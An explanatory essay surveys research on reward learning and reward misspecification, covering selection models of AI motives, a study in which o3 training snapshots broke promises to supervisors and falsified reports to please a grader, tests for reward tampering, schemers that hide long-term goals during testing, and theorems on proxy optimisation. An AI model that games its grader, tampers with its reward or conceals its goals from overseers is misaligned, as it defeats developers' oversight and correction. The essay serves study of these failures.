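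This argument depends on mistakes in the ratings. A correct reward would penalise a lie even if nobody noticed it, so the honest rule would predict the reward at least as well as the other rule. But if the users in training were never mistaken, the two rules would still predict the reward equally well.

### Which motives training selects

Training might also produce systems that seek reward even if nobody designs them to plan for it. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat training as a contest between motives. A motive gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. In their basic model, three kinds of system can earn the highest possible reward:

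- a system that seeks reward, or something closely connected with it;
- a schemer, which has a long-term goal of its own and seeks reward so that developers will deploy it with that goal intact;
- a system with a mixture of narrower drives that together produce high-scoring behaviour.

Whether a system with the motives its developers intended can score as well as one with other motives depends on the reward. If a faulty test gives points for cheating, a system that wants to do honest work will score lower than one that cheats. A correct reward removes this handicap, which is an important point in favour of the hopeful view, but it only lets the system with the intended motives score as well as the others, not better.

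Mallen and Shlegeris discuss what could determine which motives a model ends up with when several would earn equal reward. Training may favour general goals because it can reinforce them in every task, or narrow drives because they require less reasoning. The model may also start out closer to the intended motives if it has learned about them from human writing or its developers' instructions. They also point out that current models are far from earning the highest possible reward, partly because many never try the cheats that would earn more.

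*Physics of RL* (2026) offers a simplified mathematical model of one such contest:

expected reward = p × R + (1 − p) × S

Here p is how often the system reasons about getting reward, R is its average reward when it does, and S is its average reward when it relies on task-specific skills instead. If R is larger than S, training increases p. But training also improves the task-specific skills, and if S catches up with R while p is still small, the system will continue to reason about reward only rarely.

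Training in many different environments can lead a system to seek reward. In the simulations, reasoning about reward carries over between tasks at least as well as specific skills do, and reward-seeking then becomes dominant once the number of training environments passes a threshold. The threshold is higher if the system rarely reasons about reward at the start. According to the essay, these details shouldn't be taken too seriously. One reader also pointed out that arithmetic carries over well between tasks but has nothing to do with seeking reward.

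### Reward-seeking in a real training run

A system that aims to score well with its grader, the program that scores its work, behaves like one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. The models were snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

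The researchers made two copies of each snapshot and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, but that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, even though they needed it to finish their task.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap, in percentage points |
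|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the snapshots more often followed the grader over users and leadership, while their behaviour changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. In one hand-picked example, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

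These results make it hard to dismiss reward-seeking as theoretical, but they do not refute Turner. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, even if it pleases the grader only to protect some other goal. Turner's claim is about systems that value reward for its own sake. When the late snapshot believed that the grader rewards honesty, it usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished, as a reward optimiser would. But two tests of honesty cannot show that it reliably puts reward first, or why. The evidence also comes from a single run, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

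The experiment also does not show what a correct reward would have produced. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) argues that even a perfect grader might not be enough, because the model could go wrong when nobody is grading it.

### Shaping desires too little or too much

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, connects the failures on both sides of this debate. He considers a future system, built somewhat like a brain, in which one learning process updates what the system knows and another adjusts its desires to fit the reward. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the desires match the reward function, including any mistakes in it. If human approval earns reward, the system may end up forcing people to approve.

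Stopping the process early creates different problems. The system's desires then depend on what it happened to learn first, and it may act to preserve them, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he won't start wanting them. Byrnes worries more about vague concepts. A system that wants people to flourish may face a choice that fits some associations of "flourishing" and conflicts with others, and it may resolve the conflict in a way that no person would.

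Designers could try to stop training after the system has learned the right desire but before it learns to exploit mistakes. Byrnes doubts that the right desire generally comes first. "Don't get caught misleading people" is about as simple as "don't mislead people" and more closely connected to how people react.

If the reward function is correct, the designers can keep shaping the system's desires without teaching it to exploit mistakes in the function. But they still have to distinguish the function from the signal that carries its scores. Suppose a correct function gives the medicine robot 1 for each delivery and −100 for tampering with the computer that records its reward. A robot that cares about what the function scores highly will leave the computer alone, but one that cares about the recorded number may change it to a million. If tampering was impossible in training, both robots behaved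 identically there. So a system that adopts "reward" as its goal could do what the designers wanted or have a reason to take over the recording, depending on which kind of reward it cares about.

### What each view predicts

These possibilities lead to different behaviour in new situations, so experiments can help decide between them. Redwood Research proposes an "honest test", in which developers offer a system real control over its own training in an isolated setting and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The table shows what four idealised systems would do in this and two other tests.

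| What the system pursues | A familiar cue, such as the red cap, is misleading | The grader rewards something users do not want | The system can set its own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a correct reward function scores highly | Ignores the cue | Sides with users | Declines |
| A proxy learned in training | Follows the cue | Changes little | Declines, unless this serves the proxy |
| The recorded reward | Does what it expects to score well | Sides with the grader | Accepts |
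| A hidden long-term goal | Does what helps it to be deployed | Sides with whoever decides on deployment | Declines, to avoid discovery |

If the hopeful view is right, more varied training with correct rewards should move systems towards the first row. If Turner's argument is right, systems trained by policy gradients should fall in the second row. If strong and varied training selects for reward-seeking, systems should move towards the third row as training continues, and Højmark and colleagues observed movement in that direction.

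The fourth row is the hardest to test for, because a schemer that recognises a test can imitate the behaviour in the first row. A reward-seeker may also decline the offer if it doubts that the offer is real, and training it to decline may only teach it to doubt such offers. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that, by the end of a capabilities-focused training run, models in some scenarios reasoned so elaborately about grading and oversight that researchers struggled to tell whether the models thought they were being tested. A system's motives may also change after testing. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) predicts that this will become more likely as systems gain better memory, communicate more with one another and start to control their own learning.

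## Whether the right reward can be inferred from what people do

In reward learning, designers try to infer the right reward function from people's behaviour so that they can train a machine on it. Here a learned reward function is "correct" if it ranks policies according to the observed person's values, whether or not those values are good. Finding a correct one is difficult because the same behaviour fits many reward functions, most of which are incorrect.

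The simplest reward function consistent with a person's behaviour gives 0 to everything. Every policy then has a return of 0, so every policy is optimal, including whatever the person happens to do, as Ng and Russell recognised in a 2000 paper. Suppose a machine records a woman choosing tea every morning from a tray with tea, coffee and juice, and is programmed to assume that she always takes the best option. Her choices are equally consistent with a liking for tea and with complete indifference. Early methods excluded indifference by looking for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. But the machine would still have no basis for choosing between coffee and juice if the tea ran out.

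It would learn more if she sometimes made mistakes. A common assumption, that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, extends the Bradley-Terry model of noisy choice to any number of options:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value of the choice)

β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 1 and tea is worth 2 to her, coffee 1 and juice 0, she takes them about 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. The machine can work out the differences in value from these percentages. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if people choose this way, a machine with enough data can learn how they rank every policy in the environment where it observed them.

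### A rational person and her exact opposite

The machine was told how the woman chooses and had to infer only what she wants. If it has to infer both, the problem becomes much harder. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. For every planner they define an opposite, −p, which does with R whatever p would do with −R. It follows that

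(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A woman who locks her door at night may want to keep burglars out and be good at it. Or she may want burglars to come in but be so irrational that she always does the opposite of what would help. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her in more situations would not show which is right.

Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward. A machine that has no information about the planner therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever policy it adopts, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

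Scientists often prefer the simpler of two rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The anti-rational explanation of the locked door needs only two extra minus signs, so it is almost as simple as the sensible one.

The very simplest explanations are absurd. Any explanation has to reproduce the woman's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of her policy. Three come close to that minimum:

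- She wants nothing and would follow this policy whatever the reward.
- She gains a point for every action in the policy and always takes the action that scores most.
- She loses a point for every action in the policy and always takes the action that scores least.

A machine that accepted the second explanation would copy her, mistakes included, and one that accepted the third would avoid everything she does. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to describe human error in detail. For example, people offer more money for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic explanation is longer, but they don't prove it, and they acknowledge that someone could contrive a programming language in which the true explanation was the shortest.

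People nevertheless guess one another's preferences all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions* about what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply. Their result therefore rules out learning values from behaviour and a preference for simple explanations alone, but not from behaviour and some knowledge of human nature.

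### How wrong the assumptions may be

We need to know only a little about how a person chooses to rule out the possibility that she loves burglars and acts against her own preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that a machine that models a person as Boltzmann-rational, when she is actually irrational in some other way, still identifies the best policy if, in every state, she takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. Within those limits, her errors can follow any pattern.

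Suppose the woman still values tea at 2, coffee at 1 and juice at 0, but the juice is at the front of the tray. She takes tea 50 per cent of the time, juice 40 per cent and coffee 10 per cent. The machine correctly infers that she likes tea best, but wrongly infers that she prefers juice to coffee. This error does no harm as long as tea is available. The machine will always get the whole ranking right only if any error in its assumptions is limited to β, the level of noise.

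The condition also fails for anyone who regularly does what is worse for them by their own standards. A smoker who wants to quit may light a cigarette more often than not, and the machine would infer that smoking is best.

A machine can also infer the wrong reward if it is wrong about how much a person discounts the future. Suppose someone eats a cake worth 5 now instead of feeling better tomorrow, which would be worth 6. This makes sense if she discounts tomorrow by a factor of 0.8, since 6 × 0.8 is 4.8. A machine that assumes a factor of 0.95 will infer that feeling better is worth less than 5.3 to her. Published estimates of discount rates vary widely, and much research suggests that people do not discount at a constant rate.

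Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure such errors on a scale from 0, when the learned reward ranks all policies correctly, to 1, when it ranks them in exactly the opposite order. They prove that if the machine is even slightly wrong about either the discount rate or how the world responds to actions, the error cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

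A similar result holds for tiny errors in the observed behaviour. Someone who picks tea 50.1 per cent of the time has almost the same policy as someone who picks it 49.9 per cent of the time, but the opposite ranking, so a small measurement error could reverse the learned reward. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent between all policies and would lose little from the reversal.

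These theorems all concern the worst case over every possible reward function. In practice, a designer may know that some reward functions are far more likely than others. Skalse and Abate point out that if the true reward is probably simple, a machine that searches for simple rewards may come close to it with high probability, provided that its model of human choice is good enough for rewards of that kind. They also cite experiments in which a wrong model of human choice led to large errors in the learned reward and a more accurate one led to smaller errors.

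### Harmless ambiguity that stops being harmless

Two reward functions can predict the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. Suppose a commuter can walk to work, which is worth 3 to her, or take a bus that is early half the time and late half the time. She takes the bus more often than she walks. The table shows three reward functions that all predict this same behaviour, because each gives the bus an average value of 4.

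| Reward if early | Reward if late | Bus early 50% of the time | Bus early 51% of the time | Bus early 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 | 4 | 4.1 | 8.8 |
| −2 | 10 | 4 | 3.9 | −0.8 |
| −992 | 1,000 | 4 | −15.9 | −792.8 |

As long as the timetable stays the same, a machine can give good advice using any of the three reward functions. If the bus company improves its service so that the bus is early 90 per cent of the time, the first row favours the bus and the other two favour walking. With the last row, an improvement of just one percentage point changes the advice. This is why Skalse and Abate can prove that even the smallest change in the environment removes the guarantee.

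Nobody cares about a late bus as much as the last row implies, and a designer could exclude such rewards. Skalse and Abate give the example of allowing only rewards that depend on the situation and the action, not on the action's outcome. This restriction removes the rival explanations in the table, but it helps only if the true reward satisfies it. The commuter's may not, since she cares when the bus arrives.

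Observing her under several timetables would also rule out some explanations. If she still took the bus when it was nearly always early, the second and third rows would no longer fit. However, the machine might need this evidence before it acts, and a capable machine may create situations in which nobody has ever had to choose.

### Means mistaken for ends

A machine can infer the wrong reward from a sensible person's choices if it misinterprets what she is judging. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

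Their mathematical example has three states, illustrated here with a holiday. An ordinary day is worth 0, a day of packing −1 and a day of holiday M. Each ordinary day, someone who wants a holiday has a probability ε of being able to start packing the next day. Once packing, she can leave for the holiday or keep packing. After the holiday, she returns to ordinary life.

Let ε be 0.1 and M be 10. If someone always moves on when she can, she spends on average ten days out of every twelve in ordinary life, one packing and one on holiday. Her average reward is (−1 + 10) / 12 = 0.75, the highest possible.

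The machine learns from pairs of short clips that start in the same state and end, one step later, in different ones. It assumes that she prefers the clip with more reward in it, as RLHF usually does. In fact she also considers what will happen after the clip ends. The *value* of a state is the amount by which the rewards from then on exceed the average. If the value of an ordinary day is set at 0, the other two are

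V(holiday) = 10 − 0.75 + 0 = 9.25

V(packing) = −1 − 0.75 + 9.25 = 7.5

Packing is unpleasant but leads to a holiday, so 99.9 per cent of the time she prefers a clip that ends in packing to one that ends in another ordinary day. The machine infers from this that she enjoys packing. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data of this sort, the learned reward of each state equals its value plus a constant. The machine therefore learns rewards of 0, 7.5 and 9.25 for the three states.

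| Policy | Average true reward | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Move on whenever possible | 0.75 | 1.40 |
| Stay in ordinary life | 0 | 0 |
| Start packing and never stop | −1 | 7.5 |

A machine that maximises the learned reward packs for ever, which is the worst possible policy. The learned reward ranks the three states reasonably, with the holiday at the top, but it fails because the holiday ends after a day and packing can go on indefinitely.

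The theorem holds for every ε between 0 and 1, as long as

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

When ε is 0.1, the right-hand side is about 1.12, so the holiday need only be slightly better than packing is bad. A second theorem covers a machine that partly separates means from ends, and learns a mixture of the true reward and the value:

learned reward = (1 − w) × true reward + w × value

However small the share w is, the machine will pack for ever if the opportunity is rare enough and the prize is large enough. In the example, w has to exceed about 0.22, which is more than a slight confusion. If the holiday were worth 1,000 and the chance to pack came one day in a hundred, a share of just over 0.01 would be enough.

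This failure is likely when people can only rarely enjoy what they really want and can linger in an unrewarding state that leads to it. Marklund and colleagues find both conditions in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Trained on a learned reward, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute and then lengthen the time. A machine that had learned to value the first minute for its own sake might keep asking for one minute, since a cured patient would leave and give it no more reward.

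The theorems apply only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real feedback ever produces an exact mixture of reward and value. The error also lies in the machine's assumption about people, which designers could change. A machine designed to assume that people look ahead could try to subtract the value of what comes next. People might instead judge each action against the best one available. On that scale, moving on from packing scores 0 and another day of packing scores −1.75, so a machine that maximised the exact scores would go on holiday. But Marklund and colleagues cite experiments in which machines performed poorly when they learned such scores only approximately.

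### People who are still finding out

Unlike the woman with the tray of drinks, someone new to a film service may not yet know what she likes. She may try several genres before discovering that she prefers thrillers, so her early choices are poor evidence of her taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a machine can infer about such a person when it sees her choices but not how much she enjoyed them.

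They first assume only that she learns well enough for her average loss per choice to shrink towards zero. The machine can then find her favourite simply by predicting that whatever she chose last is best. If each film is worth between 0 and 1, the machine's total loss exceeds hers by at most 1. But it cannot learn anything else reliably. If she watches only thrillers, she may dislike all other films or like every genre equally, and no algorithm can determine which.

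The machine has a better chance of inferring her rewards if her choices gradually become Boltzmann-rational. It can then count how often she picks each genre and convert the frequencies into rewards. If she learns at a typical rate, observing a hundred times as many choices reduces the machine's average error roughly tenfold. The guarantee is weak for genres she rarely picks, and it requires her to eventually estimate accurately how much she likes each genre. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that real people may not manage this.

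### What evaluators cannot see

In RLHF, people often judge work they have not fully observed. Suppose a robot cleans a room and an evaluator sees only a photograph taken afterwards. A robot that sweeps the dirt under the rug finishes sooner than one that removes it, and gets the same rating.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that evaluators form beliefs about what happened from what they can see, and base their ratings on those beliefs. They prove that if RLHF ignores the gap between what happened and what evaluators believe happened, and the policy it favours is not truly the best, then that policy has at least one of two faults. It may make evaluators think that things went better than they did, as sweeping dirt under the rug does. Or it may waste effort on making good work visible, like a robot that moves the furniture so that the clean floor shows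 in a photograph.

A designer who knows exactly what the evaluators could see can correct for the limits of their view, and in some cases the feedback then determines the right reward. In other cases, more than one reward still fits the feedback, however much of it there is. For example, if evaluators rate photographs that never show what is under the rug, their ratings cannot reveal how much they mind dirt there.

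### What accuracy scores measure

A reward model's rate of agreement with people's choices is hard to interpret on its own. If people pick the answer they really prefer 80 per cent of the time, a perfect reward model will agree with 80 per cent of their choices. A model that agrees equally often may have learned something else, such as a preference for long answers, if long answers are usually better.

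Harder tests expose some of these shortcuts. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models could pick the best of several answers to new prompts, and the models scored about 20 percentage points lower on average than on the earlier version of the test. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for particular biases using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon, flattery, vagueness or the use of lists. The models preferred the answer with more of the feature in over 60 per cent of cases, and their preferences often differed from people's.

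Biases like these are easier to correct than the ambiguities described above, because developers can detect them by comparing the model's judgments with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced them by adding training examples in which the more verbose or flattering answer was the worse one. This comparison would not reveal that a model had mistaken a means for an end, because the model would still predict people's choices perfectly.

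### Which of a person's values to infer

People value things in several ways at once, so a method of inference must also specify which kind of valuing it is meant to infer. Butlin (2021), in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, distinguishes what people choose, what they consciously want or believe to be good, the values their brains assign to actions and outcomes, and their dispositions to find things pleasant or rewarding. A smoker may choose cigarettes, wish she didn't, reach for them out of habit and no longer enjoy them. A machine could infer any one of these correctly and still be wrong about the others.

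Butlin proposes choosing between candidate sets of values by asking whether a life that scored highly on them would be good for the person living it. He applies this test to the human reward function, meaning an innate tendency to treat things such as food, company and injury as good or bad when learning what to value. People learn to value books or particular friends on the basis of this tendency, so it may be the most fundamental of their values. A life that scored highly on it would probably include good relationships and little physical suffering. If making progress in learning is also rewarding, as some psychologists and computer scientists think, such a life would also include knowledge and skill.

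The brain produces its own reward signals, so stimulating it directly might score as highly as a real friendship. If reward is pleasure, a life of pleasant simulated experiences would also score highly, though many philosophers deny that such a life is good. People may also have several learning systems with different reward functions, or no reward function that fits the theory. In either case, there would be no single function to find.

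Inferring a reward from behaviour requires assumptions about which actions are mistakes, and those assumptions depend on the choice of target. When a smoker lights a cigarette, this is evidence that she values smoking if the target is what she chooses, but it is a mistake if the target is what she wants on reflection, and the machine should then learn to help her stop.

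## How small errors in a reward grow under strong optimisation

However carefully designers infer a reward function, it will probably contain some errors. How much an error matters depends on how the machine uses the function. Suppose a reward model scores a million possible actions and mistakenly gives a terrible one the highest score. A machine that always takes the highest-scoring action will take the terrible one every time, while a machine that picks actions at random will almost never take it.

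Several theorems describe when optimisation turns a small error into a large loss. In all of them, the true reward is whatever function the researchers use to judge the result. A learned reward is "correct" here if it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward.

### Low error and high regret

Developers often judge a reward model by its average error on data similar to its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) examines when a low average error guarantees low regret. It uses the term *error-regret mismatch* for cases where the reward model is accurate on the data but optimising it produces a bad policy.

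In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer could be written in many styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. That style would be very rare in the training data, so a reward model could score it wrongly with hardly any effect on its average error.

To put made-up numbers on this, let a refusal have a true reward of 1 and any harmful answer a true reward of 0. Cat-emoji answers are one case in 10,000 in the data. The reward model gives them 1.01 and scores everything else correctly, so its average error is

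0.0001 × 1.01 ≈ 0.0001

A chatbot that maximises this learned reward always gives the cat-emoji answer. Its regret is 1, the largest possible.

Fluri and colleagues prove that a low enough error guarantees low regret if every action in every state has some chance of appearing in the data. In the example, an average error below 0.0001 would be too small to lift the cat-emoji answer above a refusal. But this threshold falls as the rarest case in the data becomes rarer. If cat-emoji answers were one case in a million, the error would have to be below 0.000001. A real chatbot has so many possible answers that some are bound to be extremely rare, and they consider the required accuracy infeasible in most realistic settings.

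Developers are more likely to settle on an acceptable error first. For any fixed error, Fluri and colleagues show that some realistic data distributions are unsafe, because they rarely include the actions that a bad policy would take. Collecting more cat-emoji answers would fix only that style. If there are 2,000 harmful styles, at least one makes up no more than one case in 2,000, however the developers divide the data. Overrating that style adds only about 0.0005 to the average error, so if the developers accept an error of 0.001, no data distribution is safe.

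RLHF's penalty for moving away from the reference model helps, but only up to a point. The policy that maximises the penalised objective is

P(answer) ∝ P_ref(answer) × exp(learned reward / τ)

Suppose the reference model gives the cat-emoji answer one time in 10,000 and otherwise refuses, and τ is 0.1. If the learned reward for that answer is 1.01, the trained chatbot gives it only about 1.1 times in 10,000. If the learned reward is 2.5, the chatbot gives it 99.7 per cent of the time, although the reward model's average error is only 0.00025. As an answer becomes rarer, the score it needs to overcome the penalty rises slowly, while the amount each extra point adds to the average error falls quickly. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for RLHF with human comparisons, where a reward model can predict people's choices almost perfectly and still produce a policy with high regret.

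A developer could instead generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. With 16 answers from the reference model, at least one would be a cat-emoji answer only 0.16 per cent of the time, so the chatbot could not give that answer more often, however highly the reward model scored it. With 10,000 answers, this limit would rise to 63 per cent. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for certain rewards with unusually common extreme values, best-of-n avoids the severe failures that can occur with penalised training.

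A very high score can come from a very good answer or from a very large error. Suppose that a score is the sum of quality and error, and that both follow bell curves centred on 0 with the same spread. On average, half of any score then reflects quality, so answers that score 6 have an average quality of 3. Now suppose that one answer in 10,000, regardless of its quality, also gets 100 extra points by mistake. Answers that score around 100 are then no better than average, so a developer who selects for the very highest scores does worse than one who selects for moderately high ones. Maier and colleagues describe a general pattern in which optimising the proxy becomes useless and then harmful as large errors become more common relative to large differences in the true goal.

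### Proxies that are always safe to improve

Designers might hope to find a simplified reward that is always safe to increase. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines such a proxy as *unhackable*: raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms, even though it omits the kitchen.

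Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If cleaning the three rooms is really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 never ranks cleaning a worse set of rooms above cleaning a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Even the safe proxies stop being safe if the robot can choose at random. Take the proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom, and compare two policies:

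| Policy | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic and kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Clean the attic and bedroom 60% of the time, otherwise do nothing | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The second policy scores higher under the proxy, but it is worse. Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If the machine may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives all policies the same value. The result still holds when we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy.

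Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is conservative. A single reversal makes a proxy hackable, even if the loss in true reward is tiny and training would never move from the better policy to the worse one. The theorem rules out a simplification that is always safe, but it doesn't estimate how much loss a typical one would cause.

### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a proxy leaves out some of the features people value. In its model, features compete for limited resources, so raising one eventually requires lowering another.

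One of their examples is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four features, and their squares can total at most 100. Revenue and engagement quality are easier to measure, so the proxy counts only those two. The table shows one possible course of optimisation, with made-up starting values and a minimum of 0 for each feature.

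| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| No spare resources left | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| All features equal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises at first and then falls below its starting value, a pattern that researchers have also observed with learned reward models.

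The zeros in the last row illustrate a general theorem. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. If any were higher, the system could gain revenue by reducing it further.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the damage can be unlimited. Their condition, *compactness*, roughly means that, for any level of utility, a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or leaves utility below that level. If an omitted feature can fall far enough, optimising an incomplete proxy then eventually pushes true utility below that level.

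### When the loss is real

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), argues that compactness is the wrong condition. His example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative. True utility is x + y, and resources limit them:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

If happiness x and beauty y must satisfy 2^x + 2^y = 20, their total is highest, at about 6.64, when both are about 3.32. A system that maximises happiness alone lets beauty fall to 0, which leaves 2^x = 19. Happiness is then about 4.25, and so is the total.

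Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. A world that began at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, is now worse off, while one that began at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, is slightly better off. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. The theorem requires an omitted feature that can fall far enough, and here beauty stops at 0. If beauty could fall to −10, utility would be about −5.7.

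Compactness also rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, even though proxies can fail for such functions. Neth transforms the utility in his example to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. The new utility function violates compactness, but maximising happiness still sacrifices all the beauty.

He proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every state with the highest possible true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never produces the best result.
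- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they were.

The example satisfies Minimal Balance from both starting points, (3, 3) and (2, 2), but satisfies Actual Balance only from (3, 3). Optimising the proxy falls about 2.4 short of the best possible result from either point. Compared with doing nothing, it is 1.75 worse from (3, 3) and 0.25 better from (2, 2). The most it would be worth giving up to measure beauty and optimise both features is also about 2.4.

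Minimal Balance and Actual Balance assume less about value than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, which may be an incomplete ranking. Someone who doubts that all values fit on one numerical scale could therefore accept that losing all beauty, friendship or freedom would make the world worse than it is now.

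However, the results describe the long run and don't show how soon things get worse. Starting from (2, 2), a system could use up the spare resources and reach (4, 2), worth 6, before sacrificing any beauty. Stopping there would be much better than carrying on to 4.25, but a designer who could measure only happiness would see no reason to stop.

### Updating the proxy

One remedy is to stop the system from affecting anything the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recognise that this is difficult when the omitted features are many and unknown.

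Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting people change the proxy as the system works. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. At the start of the recommendation example, revenue is at 2 and well-being at 6, and revenue is three times as sensitive as well-being. The designers could tell the system to trade well-being for revenue while holding the other two features fixed, then check the sensitivities again. They prove that, under their assumptions, always trading between the most and least sensitive features eventually leads to the best possible state.

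The people have to update the proxy before the system changes too much, and the system must not prevent them from doing so. A more basic problem, Neth argues, is that the designers must be able to measure every feature and how much it matters, and if they could, they would hardly need a proxy. He thinks a more modest approach is plausible, in which the designers stop the system whenever things start getting worse and then look for a better proxy. They would need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that may be hard to tell if the effects are delayed or something else is causing the change.

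### One wrong value at a railway junction

A reward can also fail when it accounts for everything but has one value wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two trains approach a junction, and an AI system controls a switch for each. Turning a train slows it down, and if both turn, they crash.

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the system |
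|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The effect of the error depends on how strongly the system optimises. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a *Boltzmann optimiser*, which starts with some probability p for each outcome x and shifts probability towards outcomes that the system values more:

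new P(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(k × value of x to the system)

Here k is the optimising power. The next table assumes that all four outcomes start out equally likely. Its last column shows what would happen if the system had the correct values.

| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash | Average value to the system | Average value to people | Average value to people with correct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
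| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.90 |

With little optimising power, the system with one wrong value does slightly worse than chance. With a lot, it almost always causes a crash.

Cross and colleagues ask how strict a test would have to be to exclude such a system. They call a value function *catastrophic* if optimising it without limit always drives human value to its minimum. If people regard no outcome as perfect, a catastrophic function could pass a test that allows even one wrong value. With ten switches, the designers would therefore need to guarantee agreement on all 1,024 possible settings.

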